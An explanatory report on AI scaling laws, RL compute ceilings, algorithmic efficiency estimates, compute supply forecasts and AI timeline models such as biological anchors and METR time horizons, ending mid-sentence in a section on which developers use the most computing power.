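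At Chinchilla's compute budget, the corrected formula gives a lowest achievable loss of 1.97. More compute could remove at most 0.16 of that, because the rest is irreducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.92, a fall of less than 3%.

The formula also gives the extra compute needed to train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Starting from the same compute budget, a developer that used 200 tokens per parameter would need about 1.6 times as much training compute to reach the same loss, but the model would be only about 40% as large and would take correspondingly less compute to run.

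### Why loss doesn't translate directly into skill

By the corrected formula, Gopher should have a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, which means the probability typically given to the right token should rise from 13.5% to 13.9%. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla's average MMLU score was 7.6 points higher. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

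Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with any particular skill. A comma counts as much as the digit that completes a calculation. If extra training improves predictions of the few tokens that matter for a task, the task score can jump while the loss barely changes. Loss can also fall substantially with little effect on the score.

Long tasks add another complication because errors compound. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 36% of its attempts, and one that reaches 99% will succeed in 82%. Most people would notice the rise in completed tasks much more than the four-point rise in per-step accuracy that produces it.

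A forecaster can predict the loss of a larger model fairly well and still not know what the model will be able to do. RL further weakens the connection between loss and ability, since it trains a model to succeed at tasks rather than imitate text.

### RL has a ceiling for each recipe

The closest equivalent of these experiments for RL comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 hours of GB200 time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted 1,000 problems it had not trained on, 16 times each. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

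R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^s)

R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s = 2, about what the researchers measured for their best recipe, a run reaches 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by the same percentage, but on this curve a tenfold increase near the ceiling adds almost nothing to the pass rate.

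The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. The fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers computed the model's last layer at 32 bits, which prevented small rounding differences between the chips generating the attempts and the chips training on them. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. Some recipes that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so a developer that tests only at small scale may pick the wrong method.

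Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first half of their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that its extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted its data as well as the S-curve did, because most runs end before the plateau. Predicting the effect of doubling compute is useful to an engineer, but it is a weak basis for forecasting the effect of a hundredfold increase. Even Khatri and colleagues' longest run was equivalent to only about 250,000 H100-hours, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

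#### Toby Ord's argument about efficiency

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning (RL) is a very inefficient way to use compute. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

Ord also plotted benchmark scores against the length of models' answers. Models trained with RL scored only slightly better than their base models would at the same length, so most of the gain seemed to come from longer answers. He concluded from OpenAI's charts for its o1 model that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much RL.

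If he is right, RL was attractive mainly because it started as a small part of the training budget. Once RL makes up half the budget, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) likewise says that progress might slow once RL has caught up with the available compute.

One reply is that some bits are more valuable than others. A model may learn more from whether a proof works than from which of two synonyms an author preferred, especially if pretraining has already given it most of the knowledge it needs. Another is that longer answers help only a model that has learned to use them, and RL teaches this. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, although it made the models more expensive to run.

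Khatri and colleagues found that the gain from RL compute varied greatly with the recipe and the size of the model, which is a problem for any fixed ratio between RL and inference compute. Ord's ratio describes an early recipe at one company. But their curve is consistent with his broader point that each further step takes more compute and brings less improvement.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

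Developers also get better results from the same number of operations. If a new method reaches a given level of performance with half the compute, researchers call that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If each year a developer's training compute grows fivefold and efficiency rises threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold.

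Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models tested on standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly improved methods reduced the compute needed for training. They modified the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues so that each parameter and each token counted for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year (1.8 to 5.3). Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did. The estimate covers pretraining only.

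#### Gains that appear only at large scale

Over the whole period, efficiency improved about 22,000-fold on this estimate. To find out where the improvement came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Including other studies' estimates for better data, tokens and mixture-of-experts models brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unaccounted for.

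The researchers think this is because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach.

This happens whenever two methods have different exponents. If the reducible loss falls as C^−p with the old method and C^−q with the new one, the new method's advantage grows in proportion to:

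C^(q/p − 1)

For example, if q is 25% larger than p, the advantage grows 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, and about 32-fold over six tenfold increases.

The researchers extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute budget in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change from the LSTM to the early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction for another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

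The researchers extrapolate a long way from very small models, and they admit that better-tuned LSTMs could change the result. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that scale matters than for the exact figure of 3,360.

Their result also means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. If developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year without any new invention. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

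Effective compute is then no longer the product of two independent numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In this model, once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. If real progress is at all like this, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

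But the same paper points out that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and looking for them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find other kinds of improvement. The historical data can't rule this out, because compute has never stopped growing for long. This question also affects whether developers with small budgets can catch up, although *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that they eventually would even if gains depended on scale.

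#### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress probably comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 to the recent open model OLMo-2, and training sets from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to a much larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. The change in data made a bigger difference than the change in model design. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues for the same view, but adds that new designs and RL methods have recently begun to contribute more.

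Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than threefold, and called this estimate highly uncertain. Estimates may disagree partly because studies measure the gain differently. A better training set can greatly improve a model's answers to exam questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary web text, so measuring loss on that text would miss some of the gain.

### What comparisons of released models can show

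Developers rarely publish experiments on their largest models, so researchers compare released models instead. This is difficult because a benchmark that is hard enough for a new model is usually far too hard for an old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. They then found the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted 1,324 published scores. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

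On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available model improved by about 0.55 a year. Capability also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although the method uses no information about compute. The researchers described the relation as:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

A model's capability score can be estimated as k ln(F) + b, where F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the value of additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share nearly the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. An increase of 400 times, from Grok 4 to 2×10^29 FLOP, would add about 1.0, nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That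 calculation assumes that the k estimated from Llama still holds for much larger models trained in a different way.

With k fixed, the rest of the improvement has to come from b, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The three generations gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which correspond to efficiency gains from 20-fold down to fourfold. Including statistical error widens the range of gains to between 1-fold and 50-fold.

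| Study | Measure of performance | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.8× (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across benchmarks | 6× (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | Loss, extrapolated from small models | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale | Loss, with estimates from other studies | About 1.5× |

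These rates measure different quantities, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, raises a similar problem with three well-known figures, including the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, all of which have cost halving roughly every six to eight months. Two are about training, while the third is about the price of running a model, which developers can lower by training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that different assumptions can change some estimates almost tenfold.

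The main difficulty is that compute, methods and data have all improved together. If compute grows fivefold a year and capability rises by 0.55, then:

k × ln(5) + yearly change in b = 0.55

With k = 0.12, compute contributes 0.19 a year and everything else contributes 0.36. With k = 0.20, compute contributes 0.32 and everything else 0.23. Both splits fit the overall trend equally well, so a chart of capability against compute can't show which is right. Developers with the most compute also tend to have the most data and researchers, so some of the advantage they get from those will look like an effect of compute.

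Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Training compute did not start growing twice as fast at that time, so the most likely explanation is the arrival of reasoning models later that year. GPT-5 also scored well above GPT-4.5, although it probably took less training compute. But the acceleration is less certain than the two rates suggest, because the researchers' test detected one 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

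A controlled experiment could separate the effect of compute from the other causes by training models with old and new methods at several budgets each, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small models. But a single run the size of GPT-4's costs roughly $30 million, and a developer would find it hard to justify a series of them commercially for methods it already considers obsolete.

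## Forecasts that turn compute growth into dates

Scaling experiments measure how performance changes with compute, but they don't say in which year a system will be able to do a particular job. Forecasters who want a date usually combine three estimates. They project how much training compute developers will have, multiply it by the expected gain in algorithmic efficiency, and choose a level of effective compute at which they think the capability will appear. The forecast is the first year in which:

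training compute × gain in efficiency ≥ compute needed with today's methods

Forecasts of this kind are older than modern AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs per second. Later forecasters have asked how much computation it takes to train a model, which is usually a far larger obstacle than running one.

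### Forecasts of the machines

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Its *Compute Forecast* started from bottlenecks in chip supply and projected that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100e. The table compares this projection, assuming steady growth between those dates, with figures derived from Epoch AI's count of chip sales.

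| Date | AI 2027, million H100e | From Epoch AI's count, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 | About 7 |
| End of 2025 | 19 | About 16 |
| End of 2026 | 43 | 35 to 40 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 90 to 100 at recent growth |

The forecast's starting value was about 40% higher than Epoch's count implies, but the stock has since grown 2.5 to 2.7 times a year, faster than the predicted 2.25. The two errors have nearly cancelled out, so the world could well reach 100 million H100e within a few months of the projected date.

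The group's longer projection looks less secure. *Compute Forecast*, from the separate scenario project Europe 2031, reports that the AI Futures Project expected 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. The world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder. To reach 435, that figure would have to multiply by 2.1 each year for five years. According to Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, all the world's data centres drew an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024, for all uses.

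Europe 2031 assumes slower growth and says the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work does too. The main reason is a shortage of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. On this view, annual growth in AI compute has already fallen from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold and will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the largest single training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from about 10,000 H100e for GPT-4 in 2022 to 1 million H100e and 1 gigawatt around 2026. Colossus 2 was close to both figures in June 2026, with 1.1 million H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power. His predicted growth rate, 3.2 times a year, is also close to the 3.3 times that Epoch later measured for the largest site.

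He next predicted 10 million H100e and 10 gigawatts around 2028. At the number of H100e per gigawatt that Epoch expects for Meta's Hyperion site, that much compute would need only about 4.4 gigawatts, but Hyperion should have just 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. For 2030 he predicted 100 million H100e, 100 gigawatts and a cost of over $1 trillion. Musk's 2030 target for all of xAI is half that many H100e, and Epoch expects the largest training run that year to draw 6 to 10 gigawatts.

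### From chips to model sizes

An informal projection posted on an internet forum estimates the largest models that developers could train and serve each year until 2031. It is based on chip specifications, company remarks and rumours. One limit on model size is how fast chips can read the model's weights from memory.

If users want 80 tokens per second and the software can produce three tokens per pass, each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 rack takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If weights fill half the memory, reading them takes 12 milliseconds per rack, and reading the stored context adds 12 milliseconds in total, so the model can span at most two racks. Half the memory of two racks holds about 27 trillion weights at 4 bits each.

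Training compute sets the other limit. The projection assumes three months of pretraining at 8 bits and 40% utilisation.

| Year of model | Power for pretraining, GW | Training compute, FLOP | Active parameters, trillion | Total parameters, trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | 1.3×10^27 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 2027 | 1 | 6×10^27 | 3.8 | 30 |
| 2028 | 3 | 2×10^28 | 7.9 | 240 |
| 2029 | 5 | 8×10^28 | 22 | 650 |
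| 2030 | 7 | 1×10^29 | 26 | 790 |
| 2031 | 11 | 2.2×10^29 | 48 | 1,400 |

The jump in total parameters in 2028 comes from new racks with much more memory, which would let developers use mixture-of-experts models with only one parameter in 30 active, instead of one in eight. Such models learn more from each operation but need more text. With 2×10^28 FLOP, the best choice would be 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens. The projection assumes only 200 trillion distinct tokens exist, so it makes up the shortfall in equal parts with a model 2.1 times larger and 2.1 passes over the data.

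Training compute rises 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, but only 11-fold from 2028 to 2031. In 2031 it passes the 2×10^29 FLOP ceiling from Epoch's 2024 study, about two years later than it would if it grew fivefold each year.

The early figures for power are plausible. The projection puts each leading developer at 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, up from 1.9 in 2025. The estimates of the amount of usable text and the best ratio of text to parameters are much less certain. The evidence for the ratio comes from experiments far smaller than the projected training runs. The racks could also arrive late.

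### How much compute is enough

Forecasts of machines can be wrong by a factor of two and still be useful. Estimates of the compute an advanced capability needs are far less certain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect like that of the industrial revolution. She had in mind a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

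Her main approach treats the human brain as a guide to the size of the model. She estimated that a brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second and that an artificial system built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much. From the design of existing networks, she inferred a model with about 3×10^14 parameters. The training cost is then:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of experience, at human speed, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples needed to train that many parameters, with α around 0.8. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback, which is under a second for a model learning to predict the next word but might be months for one learning to run a research project.

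Her central values come to roughly 10^30 × H FLOP, with H in seconds. She thought values of H from one second to several years were plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The table includes three other anchors, which start from different facts about biology.

| Anchor | Starting point | FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
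| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10^30 to 10^33 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | A little above short horizon | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 10^33 to 10^36 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^36 to 10^39 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

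The weights are her own judgements. She gave low values less weight because companies could already have afforded training runs of that size and would have done them if the rewards were so large. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the combined computation rate of 10^21 creatures with brains like a nematode worm's by about a billion years.

Estimates of the brain's computing power have not narrowed much since then. Sharma cites a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra estimates that a tenfold change in a model's computation changes the training compute about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more data. The hundredfold range for the brain therefore becomes a nearly 10,000-fold range in training compute.

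The report combined the six anchors to estimate a 10% chance that developers could afford a transformative training run by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Growth in effective compute since 2020 allows a rough check on the lower anchors. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, matching Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP with 2020 methods would take about 1.2×10^29 FLOP, over 100 times the lifetime anchor's median. The world economy is not growing by 30% a year, so that anchor now looks too low. At the same rate of progress, matching a run at the 2×10^29 ceiling in early 2029 would take about 2×10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods, just inside the medium-horizon range. But the 95% interval for efficiency gains in pretraining is 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so after nearly nine years that figure could be anywhere from 3×10^31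 to 3×10^35.

### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

Many forecasters now consider Cotra's median much too late, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander traces most of the error to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well. She expected the largest run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion, and Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is about half that. But she assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch later estimated threefold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of 150.

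Her rate came mainly from a study of image classifiers. By 2019, classifiers needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to do equally well, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving, once every two or three years, because researchers can improve a well-defined benchmark more easily than a broad ability. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later work found that progress is often faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

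Alexander puts the growth of effective compute in her model at 3.6-fold a year, compared with a measured 10.7-fold. A horizon of 32 years is a billion times longer than a horizon of one second, and effective compute takes 16 years to grow by that factor at the slower rate but under nine at the faster one. The faster effective compute grows, the less even a very large disagreement about the threshold shifts the date.

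Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, which added the effect of AI on research, gave a median date of 2043. Alexander reports that it gives 2030 with Epoch's figures. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which also updates Davidson's model, uses growth of about 12-fold a year and puts the original at only about 2.5-fold, so the size of the correction depends on who calculates it.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute needed is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* also calls this part "significantly trickier" than projecting the compute available. So far, researchers can measure only one of the two alleged errors, by comparing Cotra's efficiency rate with what happened. They can't measure the other because nobody has built transformative AI, so nobody knows how much compute it takes. Some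 people who use her economic definition of transformative AI still expect it around 2045 or 2050.

The report was also overconfident. It put a wide distribution on the compute needed but used single values for halving times, as the researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out. Allowing for fast algorithmic progress would have given more weight to early dates, even with the same median.

### Time horizons in place of a threshold

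A newer approach forecasts something people can already measure instead of guessing a threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

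Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend only on effective compute, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second, borrowed from the economics of innovation, describes how research improves algorithms:

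rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises. The equation leaves out researchers, human or artificial, so in this model AI can't speed up progress by doing research.

The next step uses growth rates in logarithmic form, in which the rates of multiplied quantities add up:

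growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The factor γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too. Dividing the research equation by A gives A's growth rate as A^(−β) × E^λ, which can stay constant only if β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of E. So:

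growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

The researchers then assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research compute, which gives:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. This implies that γ was also constant, which makes F a power law. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons will be proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

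#### Testing the relation

The researchers tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, since models in each family share nearly the same methods. The horizons for Llama came from METR's tasks, though measured with less care than usual, and the researchers estimated others from benchmark scores. One common slope explained 91% of the variation among 30 data points spanning about four powers of ten, and 95% after the researchers corrected for how efficiently each model had used its training compute.

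The slope of time horizon against compute, both on log scales, was about 0.45. Going from Grok 4 to 2×10^29 FLOP, a 400-fold increase in compute, would therefore lengthen the time horizon about 15-fold if algorithms stayed fixed. But the points flattened somewhat at the high end, so a larger model may gain less.

Whitfill and colleagues also calculated the rate of algorithmic progress needed to fit METR's trend. Their estimate of 3.5-fold a year is close to the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues found in 2024, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, which is so wide that few other estimates would fall outside it.

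The historical evidence only weakly supports a causal claim, because any two quantities that grow steadily have growth rates in a fixed ratio, whether or not one causes the other. The number of researchers and the supply of training tasks also grew over those years.

#### The projected delays

The forecast of future compute is based on OpenAI's own spending plans up to 2030, as journalists reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

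Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would arrive one year late, and one due in 2032 would arrive four years late. The delays are much longer if the forecast allows for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay rises from two years to seven.

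### METR's measurements in 2026

Horizons have since grown faster than the trend in the paper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. With a seven-month doubling time, the best models would have reached about 7 hours by March 2026. METR instead reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview evaluated that month.

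Estimates of the new pace vary. METR's January table implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March cut recent values by up to 20%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear whether the fast growth has continued.

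The speed-up is a problem for the proportional relation. When the doubling time fell from seven months to four, horizon growth became 1.75 times as fast. According to the paper's data, OpenAI's research compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as the horizon. If the relation still held, compute growth should have accelerated to about eightfold a year, but Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's total compute to grow only about fourfold in 2026. Reasoning models, which arrived at about the time horizon growth sped up, are the most likely missing cause.

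A higher starting value also makes the projected delays less certain. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, about ten times the Mythos result. Models would reach a one-month horizon by about March 2028 at the old rate, or by spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months. The faster date falls before the start of OpenAI's planned slowdown, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. It could still delay horizons of a year or more, and reliable performance on month-long tasks.

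### Whether AI-run research could offset a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress takes off without more chips. People who expect one argue that compute slowdowns matter less once AI does the research, because developers could run thousands of AI researchers on the chips they already have. Skeptics argue that any number of researchers would still need chips to test their ideas.

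An appendix to the paper adds researchers to the equation, which makes it possible to put numbers on the dispute. With L as the amount of research labour and α as its share of the work:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

For OpenAI, the paper uses estimates of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. With these values, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so ordinary hiring offsets very little of the slowdown.

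Automated researchers could offset more of a slowdown in compute growth than human researchers could. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon growing at its old rate. No company can hire that fast, but the number of automated researchers depends on the number of chips and how efficiently the models run. If the number of chips doubled each year and the compute needed per unit of work fell by two-thirds, the automated workforce would grow sixfold a year. On these numbers, fully automated research could almost make up for the slowdown.

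With a fixed stock of chips, however, the process would not speed up by itself. Each gain in efficiency adds AI workers, who find further gains, but progress accelerates only if α × (λ ÷ β) is greater than 1. Here it is about 0.64, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Progress would accelerate if λ ÷ β were 1.5 or more, and the estimate of 0.95 used here comes from a single company's history.

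The equation also assumes that extra labour can partly replace experiments. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, a larger AI workforce would soon run short of chips, and the slowdown would be almost as severe as before. But if AI researchers choose experiments better, or can learn more from small ones, they could avoid much of the shortage. Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains appear only at large scale, which supports the more pessimistic case because small experiments would not reveal those gains.

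According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project guesses that AI will start to seriously speed up its own development once its time horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. If it keeps doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, it would reach that threshold between spring 2027 and about the end of that year. This only extrapolates the trend, and a model that passes METR's self-contained tasks may still struggle with the messier work of a real research group.

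Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. That fits his argument that expanding RL added little to the training budget only while RL was a small part of it. Slower growth in the chip supply would add to the slowing. If the proportional relation held and compute growth fell from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 14 months. The world's chip supply would set that pace only once the leading developers could no longer increase their share of it.

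### How far apart the dates are

Surveys and prediction sites give dates more than 20 years apart, partly because they ask about different events.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
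| Expert panel | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, defines a "weakly general" AI system as one that can pass a set of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger version must also assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay it even if AI had already automated most office work.

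The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's standard requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every such occupation, so a single exception would postpone the date. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

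## Records of who owns and uses the computing power

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, but its AI laboratory has to share it with cloud customers, advertising and search. Records of ownership show who controls the supply and collects the rent. They are a worse guide than records of use to who could train the next large model.

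### Use at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimated the total computing power that five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference. The figures for Google and Meta cover only the divisions that build frontier models, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, million H100e | Main evidence |
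|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at the division's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 | A power estimate in a leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the division's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Its data centres |

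The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. The world figure assumes that chips start work one quarter after they are sold. With a two-quarter delay, Epoch AI's estimate falls to about 12 million. The five would then have about half, although the longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, open models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

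Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch derived each figure. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that OpenAI had added chips in the same mix that NVIDIA was selling at the time, and converted the power to H100e. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate.

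The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, because the 1.4-gigawatt power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for investors. By that account, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but its cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for each unit of compute because it uses many Google and Amazon chips.

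For Google DeepMind, Epoch started with the chips Google owns:

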